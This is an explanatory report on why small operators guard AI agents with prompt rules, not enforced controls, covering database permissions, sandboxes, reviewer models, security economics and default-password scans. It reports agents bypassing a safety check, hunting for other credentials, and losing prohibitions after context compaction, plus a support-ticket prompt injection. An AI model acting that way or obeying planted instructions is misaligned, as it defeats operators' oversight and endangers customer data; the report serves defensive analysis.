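# Why Small Operators Guard AI Agents with Written Rules Instead of Enforced Controls

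## Written rules, enforced controls and the work of setting up an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database, in a loop until it finishes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user states the task in ordinary language and the model picks the steps. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it can reach. In this report, a small operator is one with no dedicated security staff, such as a freelance developer, a charity or a six-person shop.

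Operators can limit an agent in two ways. A written rule is a natural-language instruction, in a prompt or a file, that the model reads and may or may not follow. An enforced control is a mechanism outside the model that blocks a forbidden action by a fixed rule, whatever the model outputs. One explanation for small operators' reliance on written rules is that controls take too much work to set up. This explanation is plausible but combines several claims about effort, behaviour and harm, each of which could be false.

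### One aim, carried out twice

Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to answer questions about its orders. The agent may read the customer database but must not change it.

To make this a written rule, the operator types that sentence into the agent's prompt or into an instruction file (a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads before it starts work). This takes a minute and needs no skill beyond clear writing. The rules need a little upkeep. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, advises operators to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, make rules concrete and remove contradictions, because the model follows long or conflicting files less reliably.

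The enforced version is a database account that cannot write. Katz, in *Creating a Read-Only Postgres User*, works through most of it for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. With the network and the agent added, the job looks like this:

1. Create an account for the agent alone, with its own password. A new account starts with almost nothing: Katz's first query from one met a "permission denied" error.
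2. Grant it reading. PostgreSQL separates permission to enter a schema (a named group of tables) from permission to read the tables inside, and the agent needs both.
3. Cover future tables. The grant in step 2 reaches only tables that exist that day. A further command, which PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* documents, extends it to later tables, but only to those that one particular account creates. If a colleague adds a table from a different account, the agent cannot see it.
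4. Look for side doors. By default PostgreSQL lets every account execute functions, and a function that runs with its owner's rights can change data on behalf of a caller who has no right to.
5. Restrict the network. A configuration file lists who may connect to which database from which addresses. The first matching line decides, as the documentation from pgEdge explains, so an old, broad line higher in the file overrides a new, narrow one.
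6. Give the agent this credential and take away every other one it could find.
7. Log in as the agent and try to add a row and create a table. Both attempts should fail.

Since version 14, PostgreSQL has offered a shortcut for steps 2 and 3. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes a built-in role that, with a single grant, lets an account read all data, whoever created it. However, this also lets the shop's agent read the payroll table.

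Step 6 may matter most, though it looks trivial. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident inside the company in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. A read-only account does little good if the administrator's password is in a file the agent can read. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, goes further and recommends that the agent never hold real credentials and that a separate service insert them into each request. It also recommends the kind of test in step 7, because settings elsewhere in a system can leave a policy without effect.

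The setup requires a working knowledge of SQL (the language of database queries), PostgreSQL's permission model, network configuration and how to handle secrets. A database administrator has these skills, but many people who can write a good prompt have none of them. Afterwards, the operator has to change the password from time to time, review the grants when tables or colleagues change, and repeat the test after upgrades. If the shop later wants the agent to correct delivery addresses, the operator has to create a second account with narrow write access and repeat most of the setup steps.

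### Provisioning and its friction

All of this work is provisioning, which means creating the identity, credentials, permissions and environment with which an agent runs. Provisioning friction is the time, skill, delay and upkeep that provisioning requires before and while the agent works. One of these can be high while another is low. Someone who knows PostgreSQL could probably type the commands above in ten minutes, but for someone who doesn't, the main difficulty is finding out that functions and future tables need attention. Delay matters most in organisations where somebody else must grant access. Staff there can be tempted into shadow IT, the use of tools and services for work without approval from those responsible for security.

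An operator who skips provisioning can end up giving an agent all the access the operator has. IMDA points out that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. It can therefore open any file its owner can.

The work of setting up a control also depends heavily on what the vendor has built. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, offers a connector through which agents can query them. Adding `read_only=true` to the connector's web address makes every query run as a read-only database user, so the operator doesn't have to create an account and set its grants. Another parameter confines the agent to a single project. Supabase recommends both, and its dashboard fills them in. But an operator who copies the bare address from the connector's GitHub page gets write access to every project in the organisation.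 One user complained in a feature request to Supabase that the set-up screen for connecting Claude offered neither option, which made the official route the least safe one. Read-only access was easy to get, but it was not a secure default, meaning a protective setting that applies unless someone turns it off.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent's needs change with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and then asks for a summary of the same issue. The first request requires write access to only one comment box, and the second requires no write access. To give the agent exactly the permissions it needs, an operator would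 have to change them between the two requests. Nobody does this by hand, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat doing it automatically as an open research problem. In practice, operators choose permissions broad enough for a whole class of tasks and accept that the agent will have more access than some tasks need.

### What each kind of control can stop

A lecture at UT Austin sorts agent permissions by what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. The operator's main tools each cover one or both.

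A **scoped credential** is a key or token that permits only named actions on named resources, such as the shop's read-only database account. The database enforces the limits, so they apply whichever tool the agent uses and however it words the command. A scoped credential can't stop misuse of the access it does grant. An agent allowed to read customer records could still copy them somewhere else. Its permissions can also be no narrower than the service allows. Operators who register their own login application for the Supabase connector must grant it write access to every available scope, because Supabase has not yet built narrower ones. Maintaining a scoped credential means rotating it and widening or narrowing its permissions as the work changes.

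A **sandbox** limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features, so the limits also apply to any script or program the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a hijacked agent could send out private keys if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if files were open. The shop's read-only account doesn't stop the agent from sending customer records elsewhere, but the network limit does, by blocking addresses outside the approved list. A sandbox cannot tell a good database command from a bad one, so a deletion will go through if the database is on the list and the agent's credential allows writing. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

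**Allow and deny rules** are lists that the agent's software checks before it runs a command. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule and applies even in bypass mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts. But the rules match text, and the same command can be written in many ways. A rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, if the shop forbade the standard PostgreSQL command-line program, the agent could still reach the database from a short Python script. According to a University of Vermont guide, an agent can open files through its built-in tools or the command line, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. The lists take little work to start but grow with every exception.

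**Approval prompts** ask a person to allow or refuse each action before the agent takes it. In principle they can stop any harm, including those no one thought to list. In practice they depend on the person's attention and knowledge, and an operator who can't read SQL can't judge a query. Every action needs another review, and people pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts.

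A **model-based check** is a second model that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. It falls between the two categories because it blocks from outside the agent but relies on judgement, which can err. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the starting mode on Anthropic's individual and Team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to every plan. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and by default it blocks actions such as production database changes and mass deletion in cloud storage. In the tests Anthropic published when it introduced the feature, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is small and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so the 17% figure is a poor guide to its current miss rate, but a check that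 relies on judgement will always miss some cases. Maintaining it takes the operator less work than maintaining a sandbox, although the operator still has to tell the reviewing model which repositories, storage buckets and domains to trust, or it blocks routine work.

### Why a model can break a rule it has read

Security engineers like to build on parts that behave the same way every time, which a language model doesn't. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the input. Suppose a model follows the shop's rule on 99% of the occasions when breaking it would be convenient. If failures are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 such occasions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

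Some failures happen because a rule or a request is ambiguous. "Never change it" doesn't make clear whether an agent asked to speed up a slow report may add an index, the standard remedy, which alters the database but none of the customer data. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

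An agent's goals can also compete with its rules. Engineers at Anthropic use the term overeager behaviour for cases where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. This was an out-of-scope action, meaning one that goes beyond what the user or operator authorised, whether or not it does harm. The shop would meet the same problem if it asked why an invoice total was wrong and the agent, able to change the total with one short command, did so without approval. This evidence comes from a single company's incident log, so it shows that the behaviour happens but gives little indication of how often.

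Sometimes a written rule disappears partway through a task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, most agent software has the model write a summary and continue from that, a process called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without copying it or going online. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In recordings of real users at work, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest this happens because progress on the task stays on disk, where the agent can look at it again, while a prohibition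 often exists only in the conversation.

The missing text does seem to cause the trouble. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents that had the full conversation, agents with a summary that kept the limits on their authority, and agents with a summary that omitted those limits. The rate of loss of control was 0% in the first two conditions and 87% in the third. The experiment used "high-yield" domains, so 87% probably overstates what an ordinary operator should expect, but the choice of domains is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even a rule that stays in the text may weaken. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of the same kind of loss, cites work by Gamage, who found that prohibitions weakened as conversations grew longer and attributed this to diluted attention.

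Whether a rule survives compaction can therefore depend on where the operator puts it. Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction, so the agent still has any rule written there. It may lose a limit that the user typed into the chat, and for that case Anthropic advises: "For a hard guarantee, add a deny rule instead."

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. Supabase describes a customer who files a support ticket telling the agent to forget its instructions, fetch a sensitive table and paste the contents into a reply. When a member of staff asks an agent to open the ticket, the model receives both the operator's rule and the attacker's instructions in plain language. Supabase wraps query results in a warning against following instructions inside them, but concedes that this is not foolproof.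 The read-only account would stop the attack as described, because posting the reply requires write access, but the shop also needed the network restriction to stop a version that sends the table to a web address.

### The claim in four links

The explanation from provisioning friction breaks into four links:

1. Enforcement costs the operator more effort than writing a rule.
2. That cost causes operators to skip enforcement.
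3. Written rules alone fail more often than enforced controls.
4. Lowering the cost, or changing the default, changes what operators do.

In the database example, enforced controls seem to take clearly more effort than written rules, at least in PostgreSQL without a vendor's shortcut. The example can't show that operators choose written rules for that reason. Failure rates matter as well as motives. If written rules failed no more often than controls, it would be sensible for an operator to save effort by skipping the controls.

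Four rival explanations would produce the same sight of a small operator with a long instruction file and no controls.

Small operators may rely on written rules because no suitable control exists. "Never run npm publish" (the command that releases a JavaScript package) can be written directly as a deny rule, but enforcing "never put customer secrets in logs" requires something that can recognise a secret. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) estimates that Claude Code has a matching built-in control for only about 4–16% of the security rules in a sample of public instruction files. Making controls easier to set up would not help with the other rules.

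The operator may also not know that the control exists. Yan calls the instruction file a "write-only channel" because a developer who types a rule gets no signal about whether anything will enforce it. An operator who believes the written rule is already a safeguard has no reason to look for another, and has never weighed the work of setting one up.

The operator may know about the control and trust the model anyway, perhaps after months without an accident. Or the risk may be too small to matter. A sentence in a prompt is a reasonable guard for a test database of invented customers, for example. IMDA asks for stronger safeguards in business and public-facing uses than in personal experiments.

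These rival explanations lead to different predictions. If trust is the reason, operators should add controls after an incident even if set-up is no easier. If low stakes are the reason, the operators with the most to lose should already be using enforced controls. Ignorance is the hardest to distinguish from set-up effort. If a vendor turns a control on by default, operators no longer have to know about it or set it up, so a rise in enforcement afterwards would fit both explanations. A better test would be to tell every operator exactly which control to use and vary only the effort of turning it on.

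## Economic theory of when a small operator skips enforcement

An operator who skips a control because it takes too much work has judged, at least implicitly, that the protection is worth less than the work. Researchers in the economics of information security have studied this trade-off since about 2000, mostly for passwords, company networks and cash machines. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI agents, and it helps explain when skipping a control is sensible.

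### Effort as a price

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, asked why people ignore security advice. The usual answers were that users are lazy or that the advice is hard to follow. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, argued that ignoring it is usually rational. Suppose a fraction p of users suffer a harm H each year, and some piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δp. The advice is worth following only if

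ΔCost < Δp · H

Herley complained that security experts ignore the effort of following their advice and recommend anything that lowers the risk at all. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. For phishing, Herley put the yearly victim rate at 0.37%. A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would give up 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of 2.2 minutes.

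The same inequality works for an agent. An operator who counts only their own costs and losses should enforce if

set-up + upkeep < (fall in the yearly probability of an incident) × (operator's own loss)

In an example with invented figures, the small online shop described earlier is deciding whether to give its agent a read-only database account. Set-up takes 6 hours and upkeep another 6 hours a year, and the owner's time is worth $80 an hour, so the first year costs $960. A serious incident would cost the shop $20,000. The yearly chance of one is 2% with only a written rule and 0.4% with the account, so the account reduces expected losses by 1.6% of $20,000, or $320 a year. This is less than the account costs, so the owner should skip it.

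Looking over a longer period doesn't help, because upkeep alone costs $480 a year. If upkeep took only two hours a year, the account would pay for itself after three years. At the original cost, the account would pay off in the first year only if the shop had more than $60,000 at stake.

Herley was writing about security advice to people, who must spend effort every day to follow it. An operator writes an agent's rule once and leaves the model to follow it. Herley's argument against written advice is therefore a reason to expect operators to write many rules for agents, since doing so takes them almost no effort.

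Herley's argument has a weak point. Herley concluded from people's behaviour that they understand their risks better than the experts do, but admitted that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. People can learn from experience how much harm a common nuisance does, but this is much harder to learn for something that happens to one shop in fifty each year.

### A limited budget of effort

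Pricing every hour at $80 assumes that the tenth security task of the month is no harder to face than the first. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) questioned this assumption in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies, and found that the decision depended on what the employee personally stood to gain or lose. They proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security and stops complying when it runs out, so managers should ration demands on that effort as they would money.

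*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same work, adds that perceived burden matters more than measurable burden and that the burden builds up over tasks. Seventeen interviews can suggest such a mechanism but can't show how common it is. *Comply or die is dead*, which draws on 126 employee interviews, also found staff who saw security as conflicting with productive work.

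Under this theory, whether the shop's owner sets up the read-only account depends partly on the owner's other work that month. Someone who has just dealt with backups and a card-payment questionnaire may refuse a task they would have accepted in a quieter week. The type of control also matters, because a database account requires most of the effort at setup, while approval prompts require a little more with every action.

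The compliance budget probably explains less about a freelancer than about an employee. In a large company, the employee makes the effort to comply and the company gets the protection, so their interests differ. A freelancer makes the effort and also gets the protection, so there is no such conflict, though the freelancer's attention is still limited.

### How much protection is worth buying

Herley's rule is for evaluating a single measure. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, when it can choose any amount.

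In their model, an attack arrives with probability t and costs the firm λ if it succeeds. They write L for the product tλ. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus the money it spends. It should stop when one more dollar would avoid only one more dollar of expected loss.

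Gordon and Loeb make these assumptions about S:

- Information that is already invulnerable stays invulnerable, so S(z, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing, so S(0, v) = v.
- Each extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, without ever reaching it.

They then studied two families of functions that fit, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both, they proved that the best amount to spend is always less than vL/e, about 37% of the expected loss.

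The best amount is often far below this ceiling. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss, if every attack would succeed (v = 1). If half would succeed, it should spend about $41,000. If a quarter would succeed, its expected loss is still $100,000, but it should spend nothing because even the first dollar spent would reduce that loss by no more than a dollar. In the second family, highly exposed information is so expensive to protect that the firm should also spend nothing when v is near the top of its range. With the same α and L, it should spend only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

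The model has no fixed costs, so the first dollar already buys some safety. Gordon and Loeb say that their 37% bound depends critically on this, and they justify it by supposing that the firm already has some security in place, such as an IT officer who spends part of the week on it. A small operator has no such person, so a footnote on fixed costs matters more to it than the 37% bound. The footnote says that if a firm must pay a fixed cost before it gets any protection, the range of risks worth treating shrinks, and if that cost is large enough, the firm should invest nothing.

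The 37% bound does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they left open. Hausken found the first counterexamples, but they break the assumption of diminishing returns. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) then gave counterexamples that stay within the model. It starts from threats that a finite sum b can remove completely, with a remaining risk of v(1 − z/b)^k. The largest share of the expected loss that can be worth spending is then ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1), which approaches 1/e, the original 37%, as k grows and 50% as k falls towards 2. A small change to the curve's tail brings the example back inside the original assumptions. If the second derivative of S may jump, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%.

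*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to using the model, says that the 37% rule does not always hold. It adds that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many functions, and that the counterexamples do not meet Lelarge's conditions. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide for a firm that buys protection in small increments.

An enforced control can rarely be bought in increments. A read-only account removes the agent's direct power to change the data, but only if the shop sets it up completely. Willemson's removable threats seem to fit such controls better than the smooth curves of the original model. An operator can rationally spend up to the whole expected loss that an all-or-nothing control avoids. The shop's expected loss under a written rule is 2% of $20,000, or $400. The 37% rule would limit spending to $147, less than two hours of the owner's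 time, while the all-or-nothing comparison allows up to $320, the expected loss the control avoids. The control costs $960, so the shop should skip it on either calculation.

Protection is more valuable when attackers adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose a strategy too, and finds that the defender's best investment is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb prediction. Someone planting prompt injections can adapt to the operator's defences, whereas an overeager agent doesn't. A 2% risk estimate may therefore be reasonable for an agent that reads only the shop's own records but too low for one that reads messages from strangers.

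Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about the average outcome, so they exclude catastrophic losses. But losing $20,000 might close a small shop, and an owner who fears closing should be willing to pay more than $320 to avoid it. How much more depends on the owner's aversion to risk, which would have to be strong to triple the figure.

### Why the same control costs a small operator more

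Fixed costs are harder for a small operator to justify because it has less to spread them over. The shop has one agent, a modest potential loss and no specialist. If a company runs 40 similar agents and one set-up script can serve them all, the same $960 of work costs $24 per agent. For a company that stands to lose $2 million, the same reduction in risk is worth $32,000. A specialist would also finish the work in much less than six hours.

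Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for organisations that can't afford effective security. *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), Nather's post on the blog Idoneous Security, describes such organisations, using a dentist's office as an example. Their one IT person is too busy fixing problems to maintain anything. They can't afford separate systems for separate tasks, and they keep back doors to make administration easier. Free software doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know how to install and maintain it.

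Much of this applies directly to agents. Giving an agent its own account and its own machine is the kind of luxury Nather had in mind.

Small organisations also struggle to find out what to buy. Nather challenged the security profession to say what a 50-person company needs, even with an unlimited budget. Jisc, which supports technology in British universities and colleges, summarised a later talk in which Nather reported asking security experts for the minimum set of tools. Their lists ran from four items to 31. An operator who has to choose between those lists spends several hours on that before starting set-up.

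Price lists can leave out most of an enforced control's cost, such as the labour and expertise needed to set it up. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) includes an assessment of a company that had no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), even on its administrator accounts. The company lacked this control even though the recommended plan priced the tools for it at only $0 to $500 a year, compared with $3,000 to $6,000 in consultant's fees for a written security policy. The three practitioners who reviewed the plan called its 90-day timetable "optimistic for a company with no IT staff and no security budget." The case fits the idea that labour and expertise are the real obstacle, although it may be that nobody at the company had thought of multi-factor authentication.

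An organisation's size is an imperfect guide to whether it falls below the line. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, place startups, schools and small firms without dedicated security staff below it, but TechSmart quotes Nather as saying that large organisations with large budgets can be there too.

### Losses that fall on other people

The shop's $20,000 loss excludes losses to its customers. Suppose an incident would also cost them $60,000 in fraud and wasted time. The total loss would be $80,000, and the same fall in risk would be worth $1,280 a year. That exceeds the $960 cost, so enforcement would be worthwhile for society. The owner would still skip it because the shop bears only a quarter of the loss.

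Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) made externalities central to the economics of security, and its best evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint of fraud had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries surely differed in other ways, but the cost of security alone does not easily explain the difference in fraud.

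Anderson also reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The shop's owner has a similarly weak incentive to protect the customers' $60,000.

Competition won't necessarily correct this. Customers can't see whether a shop limits its agent with a database account or with a sentence in a prompt, so a shop that enforces can't easily charge more for it. Anderson applies the economist George Akerlof's used-car example to security products. If buyers can't tell a $3,000 car from a $1,000 one, they won't pay enough to bring the good cars onto the market.

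Making the shop liable for its customers' losses would raise the amount it stands to lose to $80,000, and enforcement would then be worthwhile even if it took twelve hours of work. But a small firm can't lose more than it has. If the shop's assets are worth $30,000, enforcement would reduce its expected losses by at most $480, and the owner would again choose to skip it. Liability therefore works best on firms that can pay, which are often the vendors.

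Anderson argues that owners of software platforms tend to leave out strict security at first and pass the work on to users, because they compete for developers and strict security makes a platform harder to build on. Similarly, an agent connector that works immediately with full access could win users over one that opens with permission prompts. For attacks launched from hijacked machines, Varian proposed charging the network operators, who could press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. The equivalent for agents would be to make the platform responsible, since it can build a control once for thousands of shops.

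### When a cheap control still isn't worth the trouble

Suppose the platform does build it, and the shop's owner can now set up and maintain the read-only account in 15 minutes a year. The cost falls from $960 to $20. The benefit to the shop is still $320, so the owner should enforce even without considering the customers' interests.

This hopeful version of the claim about provisioning friction depends on the owner knowing that the written rule leaves a 2% risk. If the owner believes the rule has already cut the risk to 0.45%, the account would lower it only to 0.4%. That drop of 0.05 percentage points is worth $10, which is less than the $20 cost, so the owner skips the control again even though the work has been cut by a factor of 48.

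If enforcement costs $20, the owner will choose it only if they think the written rule leaves a risk above 0.5%. If the rule brings the risk down to 0.45%, skipping enforcement is the right choice for the owner. If the risk is actually 2%, the owner gives up $320 of protection to save $20, and customers lose another $960 of protection. The right choice therefore depends on how often written rules fail, which the owner is badly placed to know.

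An owner can't tell from a few years of experience whether the risk of an incident is 2% a year or 0.45%. A shop has a 90% chance of getting through five years without an incident at the higher risk and a 98% chance at the lower one. Five quiet years are therefore weak evidence for the lower figure, but they probably feel like proof. *Informal Support Networks*, a study of home users with 65 interviews and a survey of 1,128 people, found evidence that this kind of reasoning from past outcomes affects security practices at home. Running a business agent is a different activity, though many small operators have no more security training than a home user.

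A secure default avoids the problem because it protects even the owner who thinks the account is worth only $10, without anyone having to persuade them first. Nather similarly argued that vendors should deliver products "already secured, so that security isn't an add-on luxury."

But the owner's belief still matters after the control is on. If they value the control at $10 a year, seven and a half minutes of annoyance a year is enough to make it seem not worth keeping. A default that blocks legitimate work every week gives the owner a reason to disable it, and an owner who trusts the written rule too much will try to disable it sooner.

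### Present bias and inertia

So far the owner has acted on every control that seemed worthwhile, but real people put things off. Present bias is the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight relative to later ones. Economists often model it by multiplying all future costs and benefits by a factor β, which is less than one.

Consider an owner with β = 0.8 who correctly values the 15-minute control at $320 a year. Doing the work today costs $20, while doing it tomorrow feels like $16, a saving of $4. A day's delay adds 88 cents of expected loss, which feels like 70 cents. The owner therefore waits, and makes the same choice the next day for the same reason. An owner who doesn't foresee this can sincerely intend to set up the account for months without doing it. With these numbers, the owner would immediately do only a task that takes less than about three minutes.

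If the next chance to set up the account is a month away instead of tomorrow, waiting adds about $21 of felt risk to save $4, so the owner does it now. A set-up screen that requires a choice before the agent will run has much the same effect. For a present-biased operator, the timing of the request can therefore matter as much as how long the task takes.

Inertia is the tendency to keep whatever setting is already in place. Reviewing a setting takes attention, people may read the existing one as a recommendation, and narrowing a working agent's access might break it. Many operators presumably first try an agent with their own full credentials, because that is the quickest way to see whether it is useful. If the trial goes well, the trial settings become permanent.

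Inertia also keeps a good default in place, since an operator who never reviews settings never turns the protection off. Default passwords and cloud storage provide a long record for measuring how strongly people stick with the settings they are given.

### Results that would count against the theory

There is a danger that this theory can explain anything. If an operator skips a control that takes two minutes, someone can always say that the perceived cost was high or the perceived benefit low. To test it, researchers have to measure the hours and the beliefs before they see the choice. They could then look for these patterns:

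- **Stakes.** If enforcement doesn't rise with the operator's own loss, operators are not making this calculation, even roughly. Inertia might still explain what they do.
- **Whose loss it is.** An increase in the operator's own loss should raise enforcement more than an equal increase in customers' losses. If the two have the same effect, externalities matter less than Anderson's argument implies.
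- **Information and effort together.** Telling operators how often written rules fail should change little when a control takes twelve hours and a lot when it takes 15 minutes. In the shop's case, the correct figure of 2% reverses the decision at $20 and leaves it alone at $960. If the information works equally well at both prices, effort was never the obstacle.
- **Size.** When a vendor takes over the fixed cost, small operators should catch up with large ones. A gap that stays just as wide would point to something else, such as not knowing that the control exists.
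- **Delay.** If present bias is at work, a required choice at set-up should produce more enforcement than an optional link to the same choice. If both produce the same amount, procrastination is not the problem.

The strongest evidence against this theory would be operators skipping a control that takes two minutes to set up and never gets in their way, even though they know it exists, know how often written rules fail, and have a lot of their own money at stake. The work of setting it up couldn't explain their choice.

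## Scans of default passwords and open databases

Changing a factory password takes a few minutes and rarely gets in the way afterwards, so there is little reason to skip it. Many people skip it anyway, and researchers can count them without asking the owners.

### How researchers count exposed machines

An internet-wide scan tries to connect to every address of the older type, IPv4, which is feasible because there are only about 4.3 billion of them. When a machine answers, the scanning program records the banner, a short text that often names the product and its version. Censys and Shodan are search engines built on such scans. A scanner can also check whether a database will list its contents without a password. The same method finds public cloud storage and AI agents that operators have left open to the internet.

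Researchers use two other instruments to observe attackers. A network telescope is a block of unused addresses, where almost everything that arrives is a scan, a mistake or a side effect of an attack. A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable machine and records what intruders do to it. In *An Update On DVR Malware*, Ullrich (2017) used a real video recorder instead of a decoy and connected it with its factory login still in place. Intruders broke in about every two minutes, so they can get into a new recorder before its owner changes the password.

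These scans can't show why a machine is open. The owner may not know it is open, may have judged the risk small, or may have opened it on purpose. The machine's address usually belongs to an internet provider or a cloud company, so the scans also rarely identify the owner, and a freelancer's server can look the same as a bank's.

The value of the exposed data is just as hard to judge. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* counted 595 terabytes in open databases running MongoDB, a popular database program, in 2015. But the most common database names included "test" and "hackedDB", and the latter might have been a honeypot, a decoy set up to study attackers. Scans probably count some researchers' decoys as carelessly exposed databases.

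### Mirai and its 62 logins

Mirai was malware that took over cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it spread. An infected device contacted random addresses over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine by typed commands. If a machine answered, the infected device tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. When one worked, it sent the address and login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then began scanning too. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and about 64,500 after 20 hours.

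To measure the size of the Mirai botnet, Antonakakis and colleagues monitored traffic to 4.7 million unused IP addresses for seven months. They could identify Mirai's probes because the sequence number, which is normally random, always equalled the destination address. Chance would have produced about 86 such packets in the whole dataset, but they recorded 116 billion.

The packets came from 55 million addresses, about ninety times the botnet's peak size, because internet providers keep giving home devices new addresses. The researchers therefore counted only the hosts scanning at the start of each hour. By this count, infections held fairly steady at 200,000–300,000 in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

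The peak overstates the role of passwords because it followed the release of a variant that exploited a software flaw in routers. The steady 200,000–300,000 better reflects what factory logins alone made possible.

The list of logins suggests that manufacturers were responsible for many of the passwords, since thousands of owners would not have independently chosen `xc3511` or `7ujMko0vizxv`. The researchers traced many of the passwords to particular makers' products, though others, such as "password", were too generic to trace.

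Owners also had little to gain from acting, because the harm fell on outsiders, as in Varian's example of hijacked computers. In October 2016 Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and PayPal.

Owners probably didn't cause most of the later decline either. Between September and February, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90% on the Vietnamese network VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the network operators stepped in. It seems unlikely that so many owners on a few networks would all have changed their passwords in the same five months.

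### Weak passwords inside homes

Internet-wide scans miss most devices behind a home router. To study these devices, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (*All Things Considered*, 2019) worked with Avast, an antivirus company whose software lets customers check their own home networks. Their data covered 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes in December 2018. The software tried about 200 common logins on each device that offered Telnet or FTP (an old protocol for transferring files) and on some web-based settings pages.

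The sample is biased, and the true rates could well be higher. Everyone sampled used Windows and had installed antivirus software, and the program alerted users to any weak password it found, so some had probably fixed theirs.

Among smart devices that offered FTP, the share with a guessable login ranged from 15% in Western Europe to 55% in Sub-Saharan Africa. The username "admin" with the password "admin" accounted for 88% of the guessable FTP logins and appeared on devices from 571 makers. Only 2.1% of the smart devices that offered Telnet had a guessable password.

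Only 3.4% of home routers exposed their web settings page to the internet, and 0.7% exposed Telnet. To try a weak password on the rest, an attacker would first have needed access to the home network, so some owners who never changed the password were taking a smaller risk than the raw rates suggest.

### The maker's choice or the owner's effort

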